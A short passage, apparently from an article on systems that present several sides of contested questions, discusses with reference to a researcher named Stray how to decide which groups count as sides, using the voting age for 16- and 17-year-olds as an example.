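Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five, and that some views are too rare to include in every answer. He adds that an adversary could try to make the system overestimate how many people hold a position. In the voting-age debate, the researchers would have to decide whether 16- and 17-year-olds should form their own side, join the supporters and opponents, or stay out of the survey. That decision would depend on how much say people of that age should have, which is what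 Alice and Bob are arguing about.
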